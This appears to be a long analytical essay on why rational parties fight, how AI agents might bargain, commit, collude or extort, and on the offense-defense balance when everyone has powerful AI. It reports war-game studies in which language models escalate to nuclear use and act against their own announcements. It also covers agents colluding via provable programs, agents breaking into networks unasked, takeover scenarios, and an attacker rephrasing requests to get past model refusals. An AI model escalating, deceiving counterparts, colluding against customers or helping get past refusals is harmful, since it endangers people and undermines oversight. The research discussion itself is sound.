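The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why states that know war is wasteful still go to war. Fighting destroys things, so both sides would have done better to agree on the eventual result beforehand. Fearon argued that even if a state expected to gain from a war, one still has to explain why it couldn't find a settlement that both sides preferred.

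Such a settlement nearly always exists. In a simple model, everything in dispute is worth 1 in total, A would win a fight with probability p, and the winner takes everything. Whoever wins, fighting reduces A's payoff by a and B's by b. On average, A can expect p − a from fighting, so it will accept any larger share. B can expect 1 − p − b, so it will let A have any share below p + b. Both sides therefore prefer any share for A between p − a and p + b to a fight. Fearon calls this the bargaining range, and its width is a + b, the total reduction in payoffs from fighting.

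In Fearon's example, two sides are dividing $100. Each has an even chance of winning a fight, which would cost each of them $20. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each side, and both would do better with any split that gives each at least $31. These splits form a bargaining range, as did the possible settlements in the $100,000 lawsuit.

Fearon considers three reasons why rational parties might still miss the range: private information, an inability to commit, and stakes that nobody can divide.

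Each side has private information about its own strength and determination, which can prevent a settlement. If both are certain of winning the $100, each expects $80 from a fight, and no split can give them both $80. Talking doesn't resolve this, because a weak side also gains by claiming to be strong and determined.

More generally, A will accept no less than its own estimate of p, minus a, and B will offer no more than its own estimate of p, plus b. They can settle only if A's estimate exceeds B's by no more than a + b. With costs of 0.2 each, their estimates can differ by up to 0.4, but with costs of 0.05 each, by only 0.1. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 65 percent and B puts A's chance at 45 percent. At the higher costs, A wants at least 0.45 and B will offer as much as 0.65, so they can agree. At the lower costs, A wants at least 0.60 and B will offer no more than 0.50, so they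 fight.

### When fighting gets cheaper

A person who starts a fight risks injury, prison or at least prolonged stress, while an agent may risk only some computing time and a few copies of itself, which its principal can replace. Expendable agents could therefore make fights more likely, because smaller disagreements would be enough to prevent a deal.

More fights don't necessarily mean more waste, though. Suppose the gaps between the two sides' estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5. If a fight wastes 0.2 for each side, a fifth of disputes end in a fight, and each fight wastes 0.4 in total. If a fight wastes 0.05 for each side, four-fifths of disputes end in a fight, and each fight wastes 0.1 in total. The average waste per dispute is 0.08 in both cases, but in the second, force decides most disputes. The calculation leaves out any harm to bystanders.

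The costs a and b cover everything the principals stand to lose, so they can be high even when the agents are expendable. If each agent drains the other principal's bank account, the fight is expensive however many copies of the agents survive.

Agents might also disagree less. Fearon follows the game theorist John Harsanyi in holding that two fully rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate. Governments sometimes reach different estimates from the same facts because wars are complicated and analysts have limited abilities. Two very capable agents with the same evidence should differ less often, which would leave private information as the main source of disagreement.

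### Promises that stop being worth keeping

Two sides can agree about the odds and still fight if one of them can't commit to a deal. Suppose two firms compete for a market worth $1 million a year for two years, and no court will enforce an agreement between them. If they fight now, firm B has a 70 percent chance of winning the market for both years. The fight costs each firm $200,000, so B expects to gain $1.2 million from fighting. By next year, firm A will have much better agents and could take the whole market. Even if A hands over all of this year's revenue, B gets only $1 million by waiting, so it attacks now.

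Both firms would prefer a deal that gives B $650,000 each year. Over the two years, B would receive $1.3 million, and A would receive $700,000 instead of the $400,000 it can expect from a fight. A can promise this, but next year it will have no reason to pay. Fearon argues that preventive wars come from this inability to commit, and that a shift in power wouldn't cause them by itself.

Fast progress in AI could make such shifts larger and more frequent. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to states and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war over advanced AI. Personal agents would face a milder version of the commitment problem whenever one side expects an upgrade soon and the other doesn't.

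Fearon finds indivisible stakes less convincing as a cause of war. Two princes can't both sit on one throne, but one can pay the other to give it up, or they can draw lots. He notes that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts and avoid wars. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem, because the loser of a lottery might fight anyway. Agents could run a lottery in a second, but they would still need a way to make the loser accept the result.

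### Letting the other side look

If a strong agent could prove its strength, bluffing would be much harder. Suppose everyone knows that an agent's chance of winning is 30, 50 or 70 percent, with each equally likely, and that the agent can prove the true figure. Rivals would assume that a silent agent had the average chance, 50 percent, so an agent with a 70 percent chance would prove it. The average among agents that stayed silent would then drop to 40 percent, so an agent with a 50 percent chance would prove that too. Rivals could then infer that any silent agent had a 30 percent chance, and no private information would be left.

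Governments can rarely prove their strength to an enemy, because showing their plans helps the enemy defeat them. Agents might manage it by using a sealed computer instead of a human inspector, who would remember what he saw. Each side would load its files, and a program that both had checked would estimate one side's chance of winning, publish only that figure and erase everything else.

However, the sealed computer could analyse only the files it received, and a side could leave out the report about its broken equipment. Disclosure would work best when outsiders can check that it is complete, as with the money in an account or the number of chips in a data centre.

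### Programs that read each other

Software might also solve the commitment problem. "Program Equilibrium" (Moshe Tennenholtz, 2004) considers a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. One possible program cooperates if the other program is identical to it, and betrays otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, even in a single round with no court and no reputation to protect. Neither can gain by submitting something else, because any change to the text makes the other program betray.

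Requiring identical text is fragile, because one extra space would prevent cooperation. In 2014, Mihály Bárász, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others described a more flexible program, which cooperates if it can prove mathematically that the other program will cooperate with it. Two such programs cooperate, rather than waiting for each other forever, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Under this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both programs cooperate". If it were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make it true. The statement is therefore provable, so the programs cooperate. Andrew Critch later showed that this also works for programs with limited time, provided that they can search for long enough proofs.

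Small changes to such programs can have surprising effects. In 2022, Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell examined a program that sounds friendlier because it cooperates unless it can prove that the other will betray it, yet two copies of it betray each other. If a proof of mutual betrayal existed, each copy would find it and betray the other. That is enough, by Löb's theorem, to guarantee that such a proof exists. The three called the study of such contests open-source game theory and concluded that researchers still understood it poorly.

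These results bear on the dispute between Yudkowsky and Hotz over whether superintelligent AIs could cooperate in a single round. Hotz treated this question as the crux of their debate, and he was happy with the prospect of AIs betraying one another indefinitely. Yudkowsky expected cooperation because such AIs would badly want it and be clever enough to find a way. The mathematics supports him in one respect, since players who can read each other's code can cooperate in a single round.

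But an agent also needs to know that the code it has read is the code its counterpart is running. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in a 1984 lecture how the two can differ. He described a doctored version of a compiler, the program that turns readable code into machine instructions. It secretly adds a back door to other programs and copies this behavior into new versions of itself, so the readable code looks clean throughout. A special chip could certify which software a computer is running, but then both sides have to trust the chip's maker.

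The behaviour of present-day AI agents depends on billions of numbers that nobody knows how to read as a set of rules, so nobody can prove what these agents will do, even when the numbers are public.

Agents can avoid some of these difficulties by handing a decision to a short program that both can read, so that neither has to understand the other. Each side might deposit $10,000 with a third party, whose program returns the money if both keep the agreement. This works for promises that a deposit can back, but hardly for a promise never to attack, because an agent could still attack and a big enough prize would outweigh the lost money. Hotz is therefore probably right for now about promises never to attack, though not about many smaller promises.

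If agents learn to trust each other, people lose some protection against collusion. Three sellers who want to fix a high price face a prisoner's dilemma, because each could win customers by undercutting the others. Competition authorities exploit this temptation to defect by offering leniency to the first cartel member who confesses. The temptation to undercut would disappear if each seller used a program that keeps its price high only while the other sellers' programs provably do the same. The technique that stops agents from fighting each other would also let them combine against their customers, or against people generally.

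### Racing to commit

Readable programs can make an agreement hold, but they don't determine which one the agents reach. Tennenholtz showed that they can support any feasible outcome in which each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself alone, including very unequal splits. Each side therefore has a reason to bind itself early to the split it prefers.

In "The Commitment Races Problem" (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that this could push AIs to bind themselves as soon as possible, before thinking things through. Fearon's $100 example shows why. Suppose each agent can either wait or commit to fighting unless it gets $69. If both wait, they split the money evenly. The table gives A's result first and B's second.

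| | B waits | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | $50 / $50 | $31 / $69 |
| A commits | $69 / $31 | $30 / $30, after a fight |

Committing earns A $19 more than waiting if B waits, and only $1 less if B commits. When neither agent can see the other's choice, committing and waiting pay equally well only if the other side commits 95 percent of the time. If both commit that often, they fight in about 90 percent of disputes. Smaller demands make fights much less likely. With a demand of $60, giving way would still bring in $40, so each agent would commit half the time and they would fight in a quarter of disputes.

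If each agent can see the other's commitments, the slower one accepts $31 and nobody fights. But each agent then has a strong reason to commit first, and the fastest way to do that is to commit before learning anything about the other side. Human negotiators often announce a "final offer" and quietly improve it the next day. An agent that had truly bound itself couldn't do that, even if it learned that its rival had bound itself too.

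An agent can make greedy demands unprofitable without rejecting all of them. Suppose two agents are splitting $100, and one announces that it will accept a demand for $99 only half the time. Demanding $99 then yields an average of $49.50, slightly less than an even split. But both agents have to agree roughly on what a fair split is, or each will see the other as greedy.

### Threats by the thousand

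Extortion is the clearest example of why it can be useful that people have a limited ability to bind themselves to their threats. Suppose someone demands $500 from a shop owner and threatens to wreck her website. The attack would cost her $2,000 and the extortionist $100. Once she refuses, the extortionist has nothing to gain by attacking. If she thinks there is a 10 percent chance she will be attacked anyway, refusing costs her $200 on average, so she refuses. But if an agent can prove that it has bound itself to attack if she refuses, refusing will cost her the full $2,000, and she will probably pay.

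The same agent could threaten 10,000 shops. If each message costs 10 cents and 1 percent of the owners pay, it collects $50,000 and spends $1,000 on messages. To carry out its threat, it must then attack the other 9,900 shops. At $100 each, the attacks would cost $990,000 and ruin the extortionist, but at $1 each they would cost $9,900 and leave a profit of $39,100. The shops that refused would lose a total of $19.8 million, about 500 times what the extortionist gained. This kind of extortion becomes practical when carrying out threats is cheap, not just sending them.

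Shop owners could also use commitment. If everyone knew that their agents would never pay, a sensible extortionist would have no reason to threaten them. Agents would be well suited to this policy because they could refuse without panicking. But it would fail against an extortionist that had already committed to attacking anyone who refused, so the two sides could end up in another race to commit first.

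An agent that never yielded to threats would also treat people with legitimate claims unfairly. A tenant who says "return my deposit or I'll sue" is making a threat too, and the landlord's agent ought to pay if she is owed the money. One test is whether the other side would act even if the agent could not pay to prevent it. The tenant would probably still sue, because a court could award her the money, whereas the extortionist would have no reason to wreck the website. But agents would often have to guess, and people would try to disguise extortion as a legitimate claim.

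### War games with language models

Researchers have tested how AI models handle threats mainly by having them play the leaders of countries. An early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), tested five models from the period of GPT-4. In each simulation, eight copies of one model played eight invented nations for 14 simulated days, choosing each day from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases the resulting arms races ended in nuclear use. The most aggressive model was a version of GPT-4 that hadn't been trained on people's ratings of its answers.

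In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of this experiment with one small model that had little safety training. Asking the model to write down ways of calming the situation before it acted cut its average escalation score by 57 percent, and making its word choice less random cut the score by 48 percent. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature. The result is encouraging for principals who want a peaceful agent, but it also suggests that a principal who wants an aggressive one might need to add only a sentence or two to its instructions.

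In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of games. At least one side threatened an all-out nuclear attack in 76 percent.

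Opponents backed down after only 25 percent of the nuclear threats and attacks that Payne could track. The models never made any of the eight kinds of concession available to them, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender. They also exploited trust. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time when the stakes were low, but at higher levels of escalation it usually went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and won 75 percent of those with one, in some cases by suddenly escalating against an opponent that had come to expect restraint.

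Payne also reports that mutual credibility sped up conflict, which would count against the idea that believable agents will be peaceful, but the evidence is thin. Two copies of Claude that found each other highly credible escalated to nuclear weapons on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other highly credible, but they played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing. What an agent has led others to believe seems to matter more than how credible it is. None of the models could prove that it had bound itself to a course of action, so the games tested bluffing and reputation rather than the stronger commitments that agents might one day make.

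The design of the games also made war more likely. Some scenarios told the model that its opportunity might not come again, and built-in accidents sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one. A LessWrong post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 accidents and objects that Payne's totals include them. Accidents caused two of the three cases in which a model reached all-out nuclear war, although GPT-5.2 had already chosen very severe escalation in both.

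Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games are evidence about language models, not about how human leaders behave in a crisis. This limit doesn't matter for predicting how agents will behave, but their explanation of the results does. They point out that published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and that governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. A model trained on these texts may have learned how strategists write about nuclear crises, and may not behave the same way in a quarrel about a shop's website.

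*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler game with no nuclear weapons. In each round, two agents chose whether to attack or do nothing, with the outcomes ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma. Any attack ended the game, so the agents could not retaliate later, as people and firms usually can. Across 80 games with four models, 65 percent ended in an attack, almost always in the first round. With three agents the figure was 81 percent, partly because there was one more agent that might attack. When the agents knew that the game would last ten rounds, every game ended in an attack. When they could send each other non-binding messages, only 42.5 percent did. These agents were bad at Hotz and Yudkowsky's problem, but even promises they could break helped them.

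*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest check on Payne's findings. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on single decisions in 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and repeated every question five times. In crises where nuclear weapons were an option, every model recommended using them in under 2 percent of answers and recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

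Part of the contrast with Payne comes from the length of his games. An average game had about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it. The rest presumably comes from the scenarios, the models and the way each side responds to the other's last move. An agent that seems restrained when answering a single question may therefore behave quite differently in a long dispute.

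Small changes in the question also changed the models' advice. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, although Jensen and colleagues note that some such differences may reflect real strategy. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

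When a model was asked each crisis question five times in identical wording, it gave the same answer every time on only 43 percent of the questions. On 24 percent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Threats and promises from an agent this inconsistent aren't very believable on their own, so the agent would need to back them with something like a deposit or a binding program.

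## Attack and defence when everyone has powerful AI

The extortion scheme against 10,000 shops would do about $20 million of damage, which a large city would survive. Police, courts and insurers exist because societies expect crimes of that size or smaller to keep happening. The third of the seven conditions is that the harm one person can do is bounded, so that others can repair or at least contain it. A personal AGI would break this condition if it let its principal do harm that nobody could repair.

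### Many small crimes and one very large one

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (useful) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Physicists couldn't keep that secret for long, and cities would be destroyed by extortionists, people seeking revenge, and people who just wanted to see what would happen. Bostrom considers it luck that a real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to make.

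Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop people before they act, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. He counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He doesn't claim the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

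The more damage a single attack does, the harder it can be to carry out and still threaten civilization. Bostrom describes a world where five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably escape destruction, though terrorist groups would be far more dangerous than they are now. If the same team could instead use the year to make a disease that kills billions after a single release, he thinks civilization would probably last only a few years.

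The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming more destructive, whether with guns, germs, planes or hacking. He also worried that policies designed around extreme cases tend to be bad. His first point is a good answer to the claim that the danger has been rising steadily, but a weaker answer to Bostrom, because a black ball would increase the danger suddenly, and the record of past attacks wouldn't predict it.

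### Counting the attempts

Some simple arithmetic shows how the danger grows with the number of people who have powerful agents. Let N be the number of people whose agents are good enough to help with a catastrophic attack, w the share of them who try in a given year, and s the chance that an attempt succeeds. There are then Nw attempts a year. If each succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance that they all fail is (1 − s) multiplied by itself Nw times, which is very close to exp(−Nws) when s is small. So the chance of at least one success in a year is

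1 − exp(−N w s)

Suppose all 8.3 billion people have such agents and one person in ten million tries each year. That would be 830 attempts a year. Nobody knows the real values of w and s, so the figures below are illustrative.

| Attempts a year | Chance that an attempt succeeds | At least one success in a year | At least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 830 | 0.1% | 56% | over 99.9% |
| 830 | 0.001% | 0.8% | 8% |
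| 83 | 0.1% | 8% | 56% |
| 83 | 0.001% | 0.08% | 0.8% |

In the first row, defenders stop 999 of every 1,000 attacks, but at least one attack will still probably succeed within a year. To keep the yearly risk at 1 percent with 830 attempts, they could let through only about one attack in 83,000.

The other 8,299,999,170 people don't appear in the formula. They help only if they lower w, perhaps by noticing that a colleague is in trouble or by making punishment likely, or if they lower s, by protecting whatever the attacker is aiming at. Their good behaviour alone doesn't offset a catastrophe, whereas in most of economic life an honest majority is enough to make a market good. If 99 percent of sellers are honest, 99 percent of purchases go well.

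With 830 attempts a year and a success rate of 0.1 percent, the world can expect 0.83 successful attacks a year. The chance of irreparable damage in a given year is only about 0.2 percent if each attack is so small that it would take five successes, but 56 percent if one is enough.

Under the same formula, advocates of wide access have to argue that s would fall as more people became able to attack. Suppose that only 83,000 specialists could attempt such an attack today. If each had a one-in-ten-million chance of trying in a given year, there would be about one attempt every 120 years. Giving everyone the same ability would multiply the number of attempts by 100,000, so the risk would stay unchanged only if s fell by that factor too. Novices might succeed less often than specialists even with an agent's help, which would account for part of that fall, but the rest would have to come from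 better defence.

### What happens when both sides invest more

Wide access to powerful AI makes both attackers and defenders more capable, and it isn't obvious which side gains an advantage. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that the ratio of attack spending to defence spending needed for a successful attack can change as both sides spend more. People often describe this ratio as fixed, so that if $3 million of attack just overcomes $1 million of defence, $6 million will just overcome $2 million. In the paper's models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered flaws, more spending on both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

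Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplest example is a wall along a border. Half a wall is nearly useless because the attacker can go round it, so doubling the spending to complete it far more than doubles its value. France fortified its border with Germany in the 1930s but didn't extend the fortifications along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 the Germans took advantage of the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

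Software flaws can follow the same pattern. Suppose a program has 100 hidden flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find the same share of them, independently. The attacker can use any flaw that the defender misses. If each finds 1 percent of the flaws, the attacker has about one usable flaw on average. If each finds half, the attacker has 25. At 99 percent the number falls back to about one, and at 99.9 percent to about a tenth of one. In this example, equal improvement by both sides first makes the world much more dangerous, then eventually safer than it was at the start.

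Reasonable people disagree about AI and security partly because some are describing the middle of the process and others the end. The pattern also requires that defenders can eventually cover a target completely. Garfinkel and Dafoe think this may be possible against swarms of drones but is unlikely against missiles.

A large offensive advantage can be less harmful than a moderate one. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because they need large arsenals to deter each other and fight large wars. When offence has a large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be quick and small. This result assumes that attackers stop once they have won, which wouldn't be true of the "apocalyptic residual", the people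 who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

### Software

Zuckerberg's strongest argument for wide access concerns software. He accepts in the Meta letter that one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything. But if everyone had one, he argues, people would use them to find and fix flaws in their own systems. He points out that Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, relied on open models to patch its vulnerabilities after a break-in that summer. He expects that AI will eventually make most of the world's code verifiably secure.

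Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, gives reasons to think this could happen in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). Companies earn money from new features, while security flaws often hurt other people, so programmers spend their time on features. Donald Knuth stopped adding features to his typesetting program TeX in 1990 and has only corrected errors since, and it now has nearly none. If programming with AI costs almost nothing, companies can add features and fix flaws too. Hospitals and city halls that can't afford security staff could have AI agents install updates and watch their networks day and night.

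Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is even more optimistic in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He expects that if everyone has good bug-finding agents, developers will run them before releasing any code and find the flaws before attackers do. He also expects more use of formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. He accepts that a specification can fail to capture what people wanted, and that companies will still be careless about software that doesn't matter much. But he doesn't think either problem applies to the few programs that keep people alive, because their goals are clear and they are worth the extra care.

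A repair helps only once somebody installs it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that power grids and water systems often run software that nobody has updated for years. Some of these systems can't stop for maintenance, some depend on developers that have gone out of business, and some work only with an old version of another program. Google's Chrome browser gets frequent updates and is much harder to attack. If 10,000 waterworks use the same program and 95 percent install a repair promptly, an attacker can study the repair to learn what was wrong and then attack the other 500. In the example with 100 flaws, those 500 aren't protected by the defender's repairs for the 99 flaws it found until they install them.

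Agents could also do the installing, as Barak suggests, but not where the equipment's maker no longer exists. Someone then has to replace the equipment, which takes money and years of work however good the software is. Even Naam, who thinks software favours defence in the long run, expects break-ins to get worse in the near term because attackers adapt faster. He adds that many current attacks come from people who trick closed commercial models into helping, so keeping models closed doesn't prevent misuse.

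Agents might also attack systems without anyone asking them to. An agent working for someone who meant no harm might break into a company's network as a shortcut in an ordinary task. The formula leaves out such attempts because it counts only people who decide to attack.

### Biology

Biological attacks are very rare, while cyberattacks happen every day. Barak attributes the difference partly to physical obstacles, since a biological attacker has to obtain materials, make a weapon and spread it without anyone noticing. But he thinks biological weapons depend more on knowledge than chemical or nuclear weapons do, because many people could get the materials and equipment. A knowledgeable AI assistant might therefore do more to put biological weapons within reach than it would for the other two. He is much less sure whether AI would favour attackers or defenders in biology than in software.

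Hendrycks and colleagues are sure that biology favours the attacker. Unlike a cure, a disease copies itself. Suppose an outbreak begins with 100 infected people and doubles every five days. After 50 days about 100,000 people have caught it, and after 100 days about 100 million. An AI that designed a vaccine in an afternoon would save some time, and knowledge of how to make it could reach everybody in a day, but the vaccine would still have to be tested, manufactured and injected into billions of people.

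Buterin replies that people could make themselves much harder to infect before any attack happens. He estimates that cleaner indoor air could divide transmission by 4, rapid testing by 3, and modest improvements to people's immune systems by 1.5, which together would divide it by 18. A person with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity. With these measures, that number would fall to about 0.8, and the outbreak would die out because each case would lead to fewer than one more.

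The three measures have to work together, however. Without the cleaner air, transmission falls by a factor of only 4.5, each case of measles still leads to about three more, and the disease spreads. Somebody would have to fit filters or lamps in most of the world's indoor spaces, which a personal agent can't do by giving advice. Buterin admits that many of his measures look unrealistic on a short timetable. But he is replying to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which AI covers the land with factories by 2030 and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He argues that if the strongest AI can build that fast, the second strongest can install filters.

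Buterin also says that an imperfect defence can still be useful, since a high chance of the attack partly failing would deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose. This is persuasive when the attacker is an AI, a government or a criminal business, but less so when the attacker is someone who expects to die in the attack.

In the Meta letter, Zuckerberg treats biology as a separate case that calls for additional humility, because history gives few clues about how large the risk is. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. He wants AI labs to keep reducing these risks in their models, and governments to control dangerous physical materials and approve new treatments faster. He would adjust the strategy if harmful examples began to emerge.

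Waiting for examples is sensible when each one does limited harm and society can learn from it, as happened with car crashes. Waiting is a poor policy for the kind of attack Bostrom describes, because the first one might kill a large share of the population.

The best direct evidence on how much AI helps beginners comes from Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either mid-2025 AI models or only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group completed a core set of tasks, the main outcome, compared with about 7 percent of the internet-only group. The difference was not significant.

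This is mildly reassuring. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some models already beat experts on many written tests of virology, but the trial suggests that high scores on such tests don't mean a model can turn a novice into a competent laboratory worker. However, only nine people completed the tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also provides little evidence about people who already have some training, and none about models released a year or more afterwards.

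### Whether defenders have more

Several advocates of wide access argue that good actors have far more resources than bad ones and will continue to. This argument would apply to both software and biology, even though the balance between attack and defence may differ between them. Zuckerberg argues that police and armies would get more intelligence out of the same models by running them on more machines.

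Barak developed the idea in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). North Korea probably has more than 50 nuclear bombs, which might have let it rule the world two hundred years ago, but today it is poor and isolated. He concludes that the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's, so humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence as long as aligned ones have more computing power. He explicitly rejects Bostrom's hypothesis. He thinks well-behaved superintelligences would discover any dangerous technology first, leaving time to prepare. He also expects large attacks to be disproportionately hard, because killing a thousand people at once is much harder than killing the same number in many small attacks. And he argues that the 2020 pandemic showed that governments can act quickly and drastically, which Bostrom had doubted.

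The North Korean example shows that relative power determines who rules, but not that it limits harm, since North Korea could still destroy several cities. Its neighbours rely mainly on deterrence, which works because its leaders want to stay alive and in power. Barak's point about discovery is stronger, since a year's warning of a new danger is valuable, but defenders may not use it. In a comment on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of delusions they developed while talking to AI, and why nobody had built it beforehand.

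In the same discussion, Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson, another researcher, disagreed about how far a defender can safely lag behind an attacker. Kokotajlo thought that a well-behaved AI six months behind a hostile one would probably lose, because the hostile one would think of a strategy that the other hadn't. Davidson thought six months would be fine, because an AI that wanted to take over would need years to build the physical means. A six-month lead probably matters more in software, where an attack needs no factories, than in domains that require building things.

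David Wroe, a security specialist and former journalist, attacks the whole approach in Open Forum's *Balance of terror*. He compares it to the claim that only a good guy with a gun can stop a bad guy with a gun. Cold War strategists spent careers working out how to keep two nuclear powers stable, he writes, and Zuckerberg's plan has 8.3 billion players. Even if a stable balance exists, he argues, the world might have to go through a period of "cyber and other security carnage" to reach it, and might never recover. The example of the 100 flaws supports him, since the danger peaks halfway through. Wroe also thinks open-weight models differ from ordinary open software because, although volunteers can correct accidental bugs in both, anyone who downloads a model can deliberately remove its safeguards.

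Wroe's comparison with guns leaves out that AI can also repair things. An agent that finds flaws in other people's software can fix them in its owner's, whereas a gun doesn't stop its owner from being shot. Wroe accepts that AI could be a godsend and objects mainly to haste.

Wroe also notes that Zuckerberg treats biology separately, and argues that if the most dangerous use needs an exception, the strategy can't be very reliable for other uses. That doesn't quite follow, because defence could be strong in software and weak in biology, which would justify treating them differently. But the exception still matters, because one weak defence can account for most of the total risk. Suppose there are five kinds of catastrophic attack, people make 830 attempts at each kind every year, and defenders fail to stop 0.001 percent of attempts at four kinds and 0.1 percent at the fifth. The chance of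 at least one catastrophe in a year is 58 percent. Perfect defences against the first four kinds would reduce it only to 56 percent.

### Armour, hunting and restricted access

Buterin recognises that defences can fail, but he thinks the usual alternative, central control, is worse. Bostrom's general remedy for dangerous inventions, for example, is much stronger preventive policing and global governance, in some cases with constant surveillance of everyone. Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", because a hostile AI could take over a central system of control and use it to attack. He also thinks defence is unrealistic mainly where one party gets far ahead, so spreading the technology helps make defence possible.

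Kokotajlo agrees that armour is preferable where it is available, but observes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because giving everyone effective body armour isn't feasible. The essay *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* goes further, arguing that a single cheap weapon with no defence would defeat the plan of giving everyone AI, however good the other defences were. It proposes that the United States and China keep the most dangerous abilities to themselves and let everyone else use AI with those abilities removed.

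A reader replied that cheap weapons have done ordinary people a lot of good. Rulers had to take peasants seriously once a peasant with a firearm could kill a knight, and in the reader's view democracy depends on that threat. If only a few governments could threaten anyone, he expected every country to become like North Korea. The argument is serious, but it also depends on each weapon doing limited harm. A peasant with a firearm could kill the knight who oppressed him, but not the whole province. If anyone could kill everyone, people would have plenty of power over their rulers, but someone would soon kill everyone.

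Less drastic proposals restrict particular technologies. Hendrycks and colleagues would spread a technology widely if it favours defence, and limit it if it favours offence and could cause a catastrophe. They consider it debatable whether to limit offensive technologies with only local effects. For AI, they borrow three methods from the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smuggling, developers would guard the parameters of their most capable models, and AI companies would detect and block malicious use. The first two reduce N, the number of people who have a dangerous agent, and the third makes attempts less likely to succeed. Bostrom similarly suggests restricting DNA synthesis machines to a few closely monitored companies, which would make DNA to order so that other people don't need their own machines.

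A company can block misuse of its model by refusing dangerous requests or by detecting who makes them, and Barak thinks detection matters more. Suppose the model refuses 98 percent of dangerous requests. An attacker who needs one answer and rephrases his question 200 times has about a 98 percent chance of getting it. Now suppose the company answers but has a 2 percent chance of spotting each request. If the attacker needs 200 answers, the chance that the company spots him at least once is also about 98 percent. Repeated attempts therefore help him get past refusals but make him more likely to be detected. Somebody then has to investigate him before he acts and distinguish him from researchers who ask the same questions for good reasons.

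This is hard to reconcile with part of Zuckerberg's plan. The Meta letter says laboratories should help police identify people who try to misuse their systems, but it also promises a fully private mode in which even Meta can't see what a user's agent is doing. Nobody can monitor an open-weight model on its owner's computer either. Barak acknowledges the conflict between monitoring and privacy and calls for research on it. In his 2026 essay, he adds that open models are advancing so steadily that refusals will only buy time, and that governments should use that time to detect outbreaks better, produce vaccines faster and screen DNA orders more strictly.

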